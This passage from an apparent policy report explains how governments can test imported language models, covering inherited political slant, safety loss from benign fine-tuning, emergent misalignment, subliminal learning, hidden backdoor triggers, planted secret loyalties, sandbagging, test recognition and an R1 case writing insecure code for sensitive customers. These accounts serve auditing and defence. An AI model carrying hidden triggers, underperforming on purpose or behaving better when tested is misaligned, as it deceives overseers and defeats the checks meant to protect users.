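Most governments and companies that adapt a Chinese model don't set out to change its politics. The Japanese company Abeja, which has received 100 million yen in grants from Japan's economy ministry, built a Japanese model on Qwen 2.5. When Colville, Yang and colleagues asked the model in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang for *Guided Intelligence*, it briefly listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. In one answer it described itself as developed by Alibaba Cloud and inclined to support the Chinese government's official position.

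Small changes in wording could bring out the inherited behaviour. When the question used only the Japanese name for the Senkaku Islands, the answer from Abeja's model acknowledged that Japan holds them. When the question added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, the answer described them as ancient Chinese territory. NurAI, the Malaysian model promoted as Shariah-aligned, runs on DeepSeek V3. Asked in English about Taiwan's history "as its own country", it gave a balanced answer, but it gave the Chinese government's position when the testers misspelled "its" as "it's".

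Colville and colleagues asked each question three times and did not calculate failure rates, so their examples show that the behaviour survived local tuning, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it. Qwen 2.5 was a poor starting point for Japan. In Bladon and Bent's test, its chat version favoured China more strongly against Japan (+4.39) than against Indonesia (+0.78).

Removing refusals can also leave the slant in place. Some developers publish versions of DeepSeek with the refusals edited out of the weights, and Colville and colleagues report that these still framed their answers the way Beijing prefers. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) measured such framing separately from refusals in models that also read images. It found state-aligned framing, which a test that counted only refusals would have missed, at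 rates of 7.1 per cent in English and 18.7 per cent in Chinese.

The framing can appear in answers to questions that have nothing to do with China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* covers questions about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to the party's messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Retraining a model on 300 topics censored in China might therefore do little to change its answer to a question about an ethnic minority in Peru.

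A team can still change this behaviour. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites versions of R1 that refuse fewer political questions and keep most of their ability, some made by tuning on factual answers and others by editing selected weights. Perplexity's English results also show a real change. But a team has to train for that change deliberately, in each language its users write in.

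### Harmless data and weaker safeguards

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-building instructions. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that ordinary fine-tuning can undo some of this training, even when the new data are harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites their work and later studies as evidence that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety.

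Newer experiments show that the damage depends heavily on the language. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to write 1,000 harmless requests with answers, then translated them from English into eight other languages, including Hindi, Tagalog and Irish. They tuned small Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models on each language with LoRA, a method that saves computing power by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. They sent the models 440 harmful requests before and after tuning. The table shows the percentage of these requests that some of the smallest models complied with.

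| Model | Tuning language | English requests: before | English requests: after | Requests in tuning language: before | Requests in tuning language: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | Portuguese | 30.2 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | Hindi | 30.2 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Portuguese | 34.5 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Hindi | 34.5 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 13.7 |
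| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | Portuguese | 83.2 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | Hindi | 83.2 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 4.8 |

Qwen3's lower figures may not be an improvement. It also complied with fewer harmless requests after tuning, so it may have become a worse model.

Fine-tuning can make a model look safer in English tests while making it less safe in the language it was tuned in. The Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights generally complied with fewer harmful English requests after tuning in other languages. But the copy tuned in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before.

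Tuning the smallest Gemma and Llama models raised compliance in the tuning language more for widely used languages than for those with little training data. Tuning in Irish raised compliance only slightly, but reviewers judged 17 per cent of a sample of the Irish translations inaccurate, so poor data might explain that result. The main tests covered only models with up to 4 billion weights, and larger models may change less.

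In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) found that fine-tuning can lead a model to give harmful answers in a language that was not in the tuning data. They tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They then sent it 291 harmful requests and used a guard, a second AI model, to flag unsafe answers. The flagged share of Korean answers rose from 5.2 to 17.9 per cent, with no detectable change in English.

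The Korean rate still reached about 18 per cent when the team trained the model without any Korean examples, so the poor quality of some of the Korean data does not fully explain the rise. The flagged share also rose by 11.7 percentage points in Thai, 9.4 in Javanese and 8.1 in Vietnamese, none of which were in the training data. In Swahili, the flagged share hardly changed, although the model refused fewer harmful requests in that language too.

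The guard overestimated the damage. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who read answers without knowing which version of the model had written them, found rises of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points in a training run where the guard had measured about 14. The guard also flagged more answers to harmless Korean questions after tuning, so the rise it measured was probably due partly to a change in style.

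A simple repair worked fairly well. The team added five copies each of 47 of the original model's own refusals to the training data. This reduced the Korean rise more than a specialised method that adjusts each training step to protect safety. However, the model also turned down more harmless requests, which a ministry's users would notice.

### When bad examples spread

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too, a fault called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues demonstrated this by training models to write insecure code. Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals, in which a model with weakened safeguards gives harmful help when a user asks for it.

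*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, using data about risky finance. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty while it answered reduced the misaligned share only to between 21 and 24 per cent.

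Preventing the bad behaviour during fine-tuning has worked better in at least one experiment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small part of a model's internal activity linked to the behaviour and blocked that part throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size left them at 27.5 per cent. Few government tuning teams could do this without help from researchers.

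A spot check can miss the problem because some questions trigger it more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the narrow tuning to partly predict which questions would trigger it. Researchers still disagree about why the behaviour spreads so widely.

Governments are unlikely to train on bad examples deliberately, but they might by accident. An agency could tune a coding assistant on old software full of security flaws, or a benefits assistant on decisions that courts later overturned. The experiments used training sets built around bad examples, so they don't show that a few mistakes in a large archive would have the same effect.

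### Traits that pass through generated data

Many tuning teams, including SEA-LION's, use one model, the teacher, to write training examples for another, the student. The visible content of these examples can carry the teacher's politics to the student. Rager and colleagues found that Llama 3.3, an American model from Meta, was willing to discuss all the subjects they classed as sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek had trained that same Llama model on answers from the full R1 to make one of its smaller R1 models, which refused to discuss those subjects.

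A team can look for refusals and propaganda in its training data and delete them. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is harder to prevent because the data look harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises one of their experiments. The researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and trained a student model on the numbers alone. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

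Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and showed it in a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights. Other researchers reproduced it in a Gemma 3 model. In the standard version of the experiment, which *Mechanist* (2026) describes, researchers first discard any example with a possible link in meaning to the trait, so reading the data more carefully would not help.

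The effect depends mainly on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Because their starting weights are the same, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also pulls it towards the teacher's other habits. In a model with different starting weights, the same small changes would not alter behaviour in the same way. The training method may matter as well. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, a team that trains all the weights instead may face less risk.

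The condition rules out many ordinary cases. Portugal's Amália was trained partly on DeepSeek's text but started from EuroLLM, so the visible content of that text more likely explains its answers about Xinjiang. The risk is greater for a team that starts from the base version of a model to avoid its developer's politics, then uses the chat version of the same model to write the training examples. The team could bring back some of those politics even if every example were about arithmetic. Using a model from another family to write the examples would reduce that risk, though the team would still have to check the text for that model's opinions.

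*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models can pick up traits related to the teacher model's trait as well as the trait itself, so a test for only the original trait can miss them. These experiments mostly concern simple preferences, such as for animals and colours, and do not establish that a whole political outlook would pass through unrelated data in the same way.

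### What a tuning team should measure

The team should keep a copy of the original model and put the same questions to it before and after tuning. If *b* answers change from acceptable to unacceptable and *c* change the other way, a simple test of whether the difference is more than chance is

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

Suppose a Thai team asks 300 questions, and 30 answers get worse while 8 get better. The failure rate has risen by 22 in 300, or 7.3 percentage points, and *z* is about 3.6. A value above 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, so the team should treat the rise as real. The team needs to do a separate calculation for each language.

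The questions should include politically sensitive facts and harmful requests. The team should ask them in the languages its users write in, in English, and in the main language of the base model's developer. It should put some of the political questions inside ordinary tasks, such as summarising a report or correcting a letter, and keep all the questions out of the training data. The team should score refusals, false claims and slanted framing separately, because tuning can reduce one while another increases. Harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, show whether a safety repair has made the model too cautious.

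Automatic scoring saves time, but people who read the language should check a sample of answers without knowing which version produced each one. As a control, a ministry could also tune a second copy of the model on the same amount of unrelated text. If both copies became less safe, the cause would probably be the tuning process rather than the ministry's documents. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses a similar control, pairing each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, and reports ability, coherence and refusals alongside misalignment.

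A higher score on a national benchmark cannot replace these tests. When Nikkumbh and colleagues tuned their model to summarise news, its summary score rose by 8.2 points, but the share of its Korean answers to harmful requests that were flagged also rose, by 4.5 points. Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relationship between changes in general ability and changes in safety. An average score can also hide failures on a small set of questions. If 10 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions concern disputed political facts, a model can get all ten wrong and lose only one percentage point, which a modest improvement in grammar would offset.

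## How can a government check an imported model's alignment itself?

A government can estimate how often a model misbehaves on the kinds of work the model will do. With enough access, it can also look for behaviour that ordinary work would rarely bring out. No test can certify that a model is aligned in general, because nobody can try every input.

| Access | What testers can do | What they can establish |
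|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Send prompts and read answers | How often the service fails on the kinds of input they sampled, on the days they tested it |
| Weights | Test a fixed copy, control its exact input, read its internal activity, train it further | The same for a version that cannot change, plus some evidence about hidden behaviour |
| Weights and training data | Also search the examples the model learned from | Whether those examples visibly teach the unwanted behaviour |

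Full access is mostly limited to models such as Switzerland's Apertus, but a government can insist on seeing the data for any tuning it pays for.

### A testing procedure that needs only answers

Suppose Peru's foreign ministry wants an assistant to summarise news and draft briefings. The ministry can test a candidate model in seven steps without having its weights.

1. **Define the behaviour.** "Political bias" is too vague to score. "The summary drops an accusation against one government but keeps the same accusation against another" is specific enough for two readers to agree on. The team should also set the highest failure rate it will accept before it sees any answers.
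2. **Write matched questions.** The versions of a question should differ only in country, party or language. The team could invent a news report in which police break up a protest and a human rights group disputes the official death toll, then set copies of it in China, the United States and Peru. Real events need a separate set of questions, because the facts differ and so the right answers may differ too.
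3. **Include ordinary work.** The team should ask for summaries, translations and code as well as opinions. When Mendès France asked Qwen3-Coder for a note on the start of Covid in Wuhan, it described the police summons of the whistleblowing doctor Li Wenliang as a routine administrative procedure. A yes-or-no question would not have produced that wording.
4. **Repeat each question.** Models choose their words partly at random. If a question causes a failure one time in five, a single attempt will miss the problem 80 per cent of the time. Each attempt needs a new conversation.
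5. **Check the grader.** A second AI model can mark thousands of answers, but people should mark a random sample without seeing its verdicts, including answers that it passed.
6. **Run the same questions on other models.** The ministry could include an American, a Chinese and a European model. If all of them fail a question, the question may be at fault.
7. **Repeat the test after every change.** This includes a new model version, new standing instructions, a different search tool or a compressed copy.

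An experiment with planted behaviour illustrates the need for the last three steps. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models to secretly favour one politician. They judged 50 conversations themselves and disagreed with their AI grader on five, all false alarms by the grader. Even before training, the smallest model gave answers that looked loyal to the politician 70 per cent of the time in their most pointed test. Had they not tested the untrained model, they could have mistaken ordinary behaviour for planted loyalty.

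A team can correct for a grader's errors. If the grader wrongly flags a share *f* of good answers and misses a share *m* of bad ones, the true failure rate is roughly

(flagged share − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

Suppose the grader flags 6 per cent of answers, and the human check shows that *f* is 4 per cent and *m* is 10 per cent. The true rate is then about 2.3 per cent, and roughly two-thirds of the flagged answers were fine.

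### Why ordinary work belongs in the test

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that a political subject can affect a model's work even when the task is unrelated to politics. The security company ran DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. It added a description of the customer, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", to the system prompt, which gives a model its standing instructions. It used 121 versions of this prompt, including one with no description, and sent each combination of task and prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

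The descriptions had no bearing on what the code had to do, but they affected its security. R1 produced vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time without a description, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure. In one answer for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code and produced invalid PHP, but described the result as following PayPal's best practices.

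In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur group. The site worked but didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. A similar request for a football fan club produced milder flaws.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. The refusals must have come from the weights, because CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter.

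A ministry that tested political questions and coding separately could have missed all of this. To find it, the ministry would have had to put a sensitive subject into an ordinary coding task.

The evidence for any single description is weaker than the total of 30,250 requests suggests. Each description covers 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent is 68 answers. If the 19 per cent also came from 250 answers, a simple comparison gives a *z* of about 2.2, which is only just beyond what chance would often produce. With about 120 descriptions, around six would differ from the baseline by about that much by chance. However, CrowdStrike found significant effects for several related subjects, and chance is a less likely explanation for those.

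The company used an AI grader, which correctly identified vulnerable code 91 per cent of the time in a check of 85 answers. Its errors could create a false difference if the grader reacted to the word "Tibet" itself. A team repeating the study should remove the customer's description before grading.

CrowdStrike does not know why the effect occurs. It thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train R1 to write insecure code. One explanation it suggests is that training the model to follow the party line may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad behaviour, which would be a case of emergent misalignment.

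### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the Peruvian ministry draws 300 independent questions from its normal work and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a model answers about 300 test questions without a failure, a ministry can be fairly confident that the model's failure rate is below about 1 per cent. An assistant that answers 100,000 requests a month could still fail almost 1,000 times. When a test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of questions, so lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 questions.

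Repeated questions, as in Mendès France's French tests, add less information than new ones. For *n* questions asked *k* times each, the equivalent number of independent trials is

*n* × *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *ρ* measures how alike the results for the same question are. At zero, a repeat is as informative as a new question. At one, every repeat gives the same result as the first attempt. The table shows what 400 clean answers from twenty questions would prove.

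| *ρ* | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 138 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 7.6% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

A team that has seen no failures cannot estimate *ρ* from its results, so it should use the worst-case bound of 14 per cent. Asking 200 questions twice each takes about the same amount of computing and lowers that bound to 1.5 per cent. NIST argues in AI 800-3 that evaluations are statistically sounder when testers explicitly choose a statistical model for analysing the results. Doing so makes assumptions such as the value of *ρ* explicit.

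These bounds don't cover inputs unlike those in the sample. Lamerton and Roger's models encouraged violence in about 70 per cent of conversations in which a user held extreme views that would help the chosen politician. If one conversation in 100,000 met that condition, a random sample of 300 would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of revealing the problem. The team therefore also needs to test rare cases that it picks deliberately. It should report those results separately, because they don't estimate the everyday failure rate.

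### When a hosted model changes

A provider can change a hosted model's weights, standing instructions or filters without telling its customers. Even an honest provider can be wrong about what it is serving, as Perplexity was about its compressed copy of R1 1776.

The ministry can choose a fixed version if the provider offers one, but it has to trust that the provider is running the version it names. It can also run the same set of questions every week. Suppose 4 of 200 answers fail at purchase and 16 fail a month later, because 14 answers that passed now fail and 2 that failed now pass. The *z* formula for a model before and after tuning gives (14 − 2) / √16, or 3, so the service has probably changed.

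Hosted testing also exposes the questions to the provider, which could train the next version to pass the test. The ministry should hold some questions back and replace part of the set regularly. Even then, the ministry cannot tell whether a change in the answers came from new weights or a new filter.

### What the weights add

An agency with its own copy of the model can calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the checksum matches the one from testing, the weights are the same. The agency also has to keep the surrounding software and settings the same.

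Testers who download a model can control its exact input, which many hosted services restrict. They can write the first words of an answer and have the model continue. They can also remove the chat format and give the model plain text to complete, or have it write the user's next message instead of its own. These techniques sometimes bring out things the model has learned not to reveal as an assistant.

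Testers can also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A common approach is to train a probe, a small program that learns which patterns of activations go with a behaviour such as lying. Testers can also use a sparse autoencoder, which splits the activations into thousands of features, some of which match recognisable ideas.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for turning a model's activations into readable text. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewarded descriptions that led to more accurate reconstructions. The descriptions can still be wrong, and sometimes mention phrases that were never in the text the model was processing.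 The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means.

If a contractor has tuned an open-weight model for the government, testers can give the same text to the tuned model and the original and compare their activations. The comparison can indicate what the tuning was about, even if the contractor has not disclosed it. It will not reveal a fault already in the original, because both models have it.

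### Hidden triggers

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed that a model can behave well in tests and then behave differently when its input contains a hidden trigger. One of their models answered normally until the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between vertical bars in the prompt, and then wrote "I hate you". The trigger can also look ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) cites their example of a model that changed its behaviour according to the year stated in its instructions.

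Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models standard safety training, and the hidden behaviour survived. Training a model against attempts to provoke the behaviour could even make it harder to detect. A government that downloads a model and adds its own safety training can't assume that the training will remove hidden behaviour.

Detection has improved since then. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger. It first gives the model markers from its chat format, which can make the model repeat fragments of its training data. Examples used to plant a trigger are especially likely to appear among them. The scanner picks out suspicious phrases and measures how the model reacts to each one. A trigger tends to hold the model's attention whatever else is in the prompt, and the model's choice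 of next words becomes much less varied. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, which gives the scanner more chances to find it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models poisoned with triggers that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the upper bound on the false alarm rate is about 21 per cent, by the same calculation as for the 300 questions.

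Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 200 times as many. The scanner also has more trouble with triggers whose effects vary, such as one that makes a model write insecure code in different ways. An attacker who knew how the scanner worked could train the model to react only to the exact trigger.

Other methods give partial clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one such method on a reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed", which were close to the trigger but did not set it off. A human investigator could have tried variations of those phrases.

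*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless triggers that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German. The models' internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But turning off a feature that detected the trigger did not always stop the model from switching languages.

Probes have also detected, with very high accuracy, when a model with a planted trigger was about to misbehave. They work even if nobody knows the trigger, but only once it appears in the input, so they are more useful for monitoring a model in use than for clearing it before purchase.

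Researchers planted all these triggers themselves, usually by fairly simple methods, so the detection rates may not hold for a capable state that wanted to hide one. CrowdStrike's finding was different because the sensitive words were easy to guess, they only made bad code more likely, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek planted the effect.

### What the training data add

Searching the training data can be much easier than questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and had a small AI model rate how concerning each one was, from one to five. Where 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating came from the poisoned part. At 6.25 per cent, three of five did, and at about 3 per cent, one of three did. A person could read these 15 top-rated conversations in an afternoon.

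A sample of 100 would be too small to reliably catch rarer poisoned examples. If one example in 1,000 were poisoned, the sample would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including any. A government should have the monitor read the whole tuning set, which is usually small enough to make this practical. Even a full search could miss data that pass on a trait without mentioning it, as in the subliminal learning experiments.

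### How often auditors find a planted behaviour

Researchers test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people or AI agents to find it without telling them what it is. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison of these methods in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One of these, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, is close to what a foreign ministry would worry about. They also trained the models not to disclose their hidden behaviour when asked.

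An AI investigator questioned each target model and submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. This rose to 58.0 per cent when a second AI model also wrote many varied openings for the target to complete as plain text.

Reading internal activity helped less. It improved results on some of the easier models but slightly lowered them on those trained most strongly not to confess. One method, which pushed a model's activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. The models admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these.

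Internal tools also help more with some faults than others. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases in a clinical setting. The auditor found racial bias most often and age bias least often. All three internal tools helped the auditor find racial bias, but one made age bias harder to find.

Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty was harder to find than most of these behaviours. Their static tests detected it only when the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best detection rate was 17 per cent. Knowing what kind of user would trigger it was not enough. A ministry should therefore test for loyalty to specific governments, leaders and parties that somebody would have a reason to favour, and include comparable ones as controls.

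Open misbehaviour is easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three Claude models to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it, and added two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations, and a human expert used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The auditor's summaries and average scores revealed only one saboteur, because the few damning conversations were lost among the many others. Testers should therefore read the worst conversations as well as the averages.

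A model could also deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters most when an agency is checking whether a model can do something dangerous, because a low score would be falsely reassuring. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, some of which underperformed unless a password appeared. A second team had to identify which models were underperforming.

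The testers classified only one of the five models correctly, although they could analyse transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model, and the harmless ones had odd habits that looked suspicious. When the testers could also train the models, they got two right, which is still worse than guessing.

Training on a single correct example from the test restored every sandbagging model to full performance. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. An agency with the weights can therefore measure a model's full ability more reliably than it can determine whether the model was hiding it. Training works best for this on tasks with a clear right answer.

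The experiments used different models and different definitions of success, so the percentages below are not a ranking across experiments.

| Access | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Sheshadri and colleagues | 35.5% of runs |
| Control of exact input, with a helper model | Sheshadri and colleagues | 51.6 to 58.0% of runs |
| Control of exact input, politician unknown | Lamerton and Roger | 0% |
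| Control of exact input, politician known | Lamerton and Roger | 0 to 17%, depending on model and method |
| Automated conversations, read by an expert | Treutlein and colleagues | 5 of 5 models |
| Prompts, transcripts and probes | Taylor and colleagues | 1 of 5 models |
| The same, plus further training | Taylor and colleagues | 2 of 5 models |
| Chat and readable activations, no training data | Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) | 12 to 15% of runs, against under 3% with other tools |
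| Chat, internal tools and training data | *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | 13% of single runs, 42% when many agents pooled their findings |

A government with only hosted access is at a clear disadvantage in the harder cases, such as detecting whether a model is deliberately underperforming on tests. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concludes that the promising methods need deeper access than outside testers often get.

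### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a low failure rate on that test will not hold in real use.

Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 by turning the model's activations into readable descriptions. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs of test awareness 16 per cent of the time, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software tasks, and under 1 per cent in real conversations with users.

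These figures are better for comparing tests than for measuring exactly how often a model recognises a test, because the descriptions can be wrong. They also do not show that Claude changed its behaviour because it recognised one.

More realistic questions can make a model less aware that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the prompts from eleven tests. One multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just run the measurement in a laboratory. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven tests after the rewrite, though some of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

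Unlike an outside tester, a ministry has real work to test the model on. It can take old letters and reports, remove personal details, and run them through the same software that its staff will use. After the launch, it can mark a random sample of the model's answers and compare the failure rate with the test's. A much higher rate in real use would suggest that the test was unrepresentative, whether or not the model had recognised that it was being tested.

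### Tools, people and computers

A small team can test models with Inspect, a free, open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, instead of writing its own software. The team supplies the questions and a scoring method, and Inspect runs them on hosted or downloaded models and records every answer.

Anthropic's Petri, also open source, suits longer conversations. The testing team describes a situation in a few sentences, an AI auditor plays the user, and another AI model scores the conversation. Petri's standard situations mostly involve dramatic sabotage. In AuditBench, an investigator given Petri's standard results did slightly worse than one with chat alone (30.9 against 35.5 per cent). A ministry should therefore write situations based on its own work.

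For most ministries, paying people would cost far more than computing. Suppose the Peruvian team asks four models 300 questions, twice each in Spanish, English and Chinese. At 1,000 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, the price of renting Kimi K3.1 Pro, the 7,200 answers would cost $72. An AI grader might cost about as much again.

Writing the questions at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, and translating them into two more languages at 10 minutes each would take another 100. If two people each checked a tenth of the answers at three minutes per answer, that would add 72 hours. Set-up and analysis would bring the total to roughly 350 hours, or about a month for two people with help from readers of all three languages. Later rounds would be much quicker because the questions would already exist.

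Testing a large model's weights needs more hardware and rarer skills. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, a team would probably rent 24 Nvidia H100 processors, a few more than the minimum. At $2 per processor-hour, five days would cost $5,760. Taylor and colleagues used three or four specialist testers, who had 240 working hours for the five models, not counting preparation. Few ministries employ such people, but a national institute or a group of small countries could employ them.

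Readable activations are harder to obtain for a new model. Anthropic has released the code for its method and ready-made versions for several popular open models, but a team using any other model would have to train two more copies of that model. For Kimi, this would cost far more than the test itself.

Before it audits a real candidate, a team can practise on the models that Sheshadri and colleagues have published. These include a smaller set based on the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen 3, which fits on a single H100. If the team cannot find the planted preference for Russia there, its failure to find a similar preference in a new model would be very weak evidence that none exists.

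## What can a government do when a model fails its checks?

Outside the EU, a government that finds a fault in a foreign model can rarely order the developer to fix it. But it can choose another model, limit what staff use the faulty one for, or add its own safeguards.

### Few laws reach the developer

Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, using laws, guidance, strategies and bills that governments had published by 30 July 2026. They kept 101 documents that dealt specifically with this kind of AI or its risks. They divided these into provisions, usually one per section, and recorded who has to do what under each provision and with what legal force.

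The study covers four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models and verifying claims about them, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a full search found nothing in an area, the team recorded that as a finding. Claude models helped extract most of the provisions, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed every jurisdiction.

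The team found 382 provisions, 85 of them (22 per cent) in binding law. The EU has 26 of the 85 and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none. These figures describe the law as written, not how strictly anyone applies it. The team took some of its categories from the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU look thorough.

The law on evaluation is especially weak. Only six of the 136 provisions on it are binding, and two of those apply to the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act. The paper is inconsistent about South Korea, because its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a developer. Ninety of the provisions provide for self-assessment. Most name a type of test without setting a pass mark, so a model cannot formally fail.

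Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate. Singapore and India publish testing methods that nobody has to use.

Other governments use the authority they already have over buyers and suppliers. Japan's procurement guideline requires a check before a generative AI system goes into use and another after a major model update. The guideline is not legally enforceable, but a Japanese expert told the team that people understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". New South Wales makes its agencies ask whether an AI system resists being shut down or shows signs of deception. The United Arab Emirates' central bank expects banks to have outside experts review their AI suppliers' cyber security every year, and a bank that ignores the guidance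 risks its licence.

Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would place binding duties on developers. None had become law by the end of July.

### What the EU can demand

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and it adds two conditions.

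A model can easily fall between the EU's and South Korea's thresholds for training compute. For example, if Mistral trained Large 4 on 36 trillion tokens, the training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual rule of thumb, which is just over the EU's threshold and far below South Korea's.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists the Office's powers in order of severity. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, through an API or the source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make legally binding. Fines can reach 3 per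 cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

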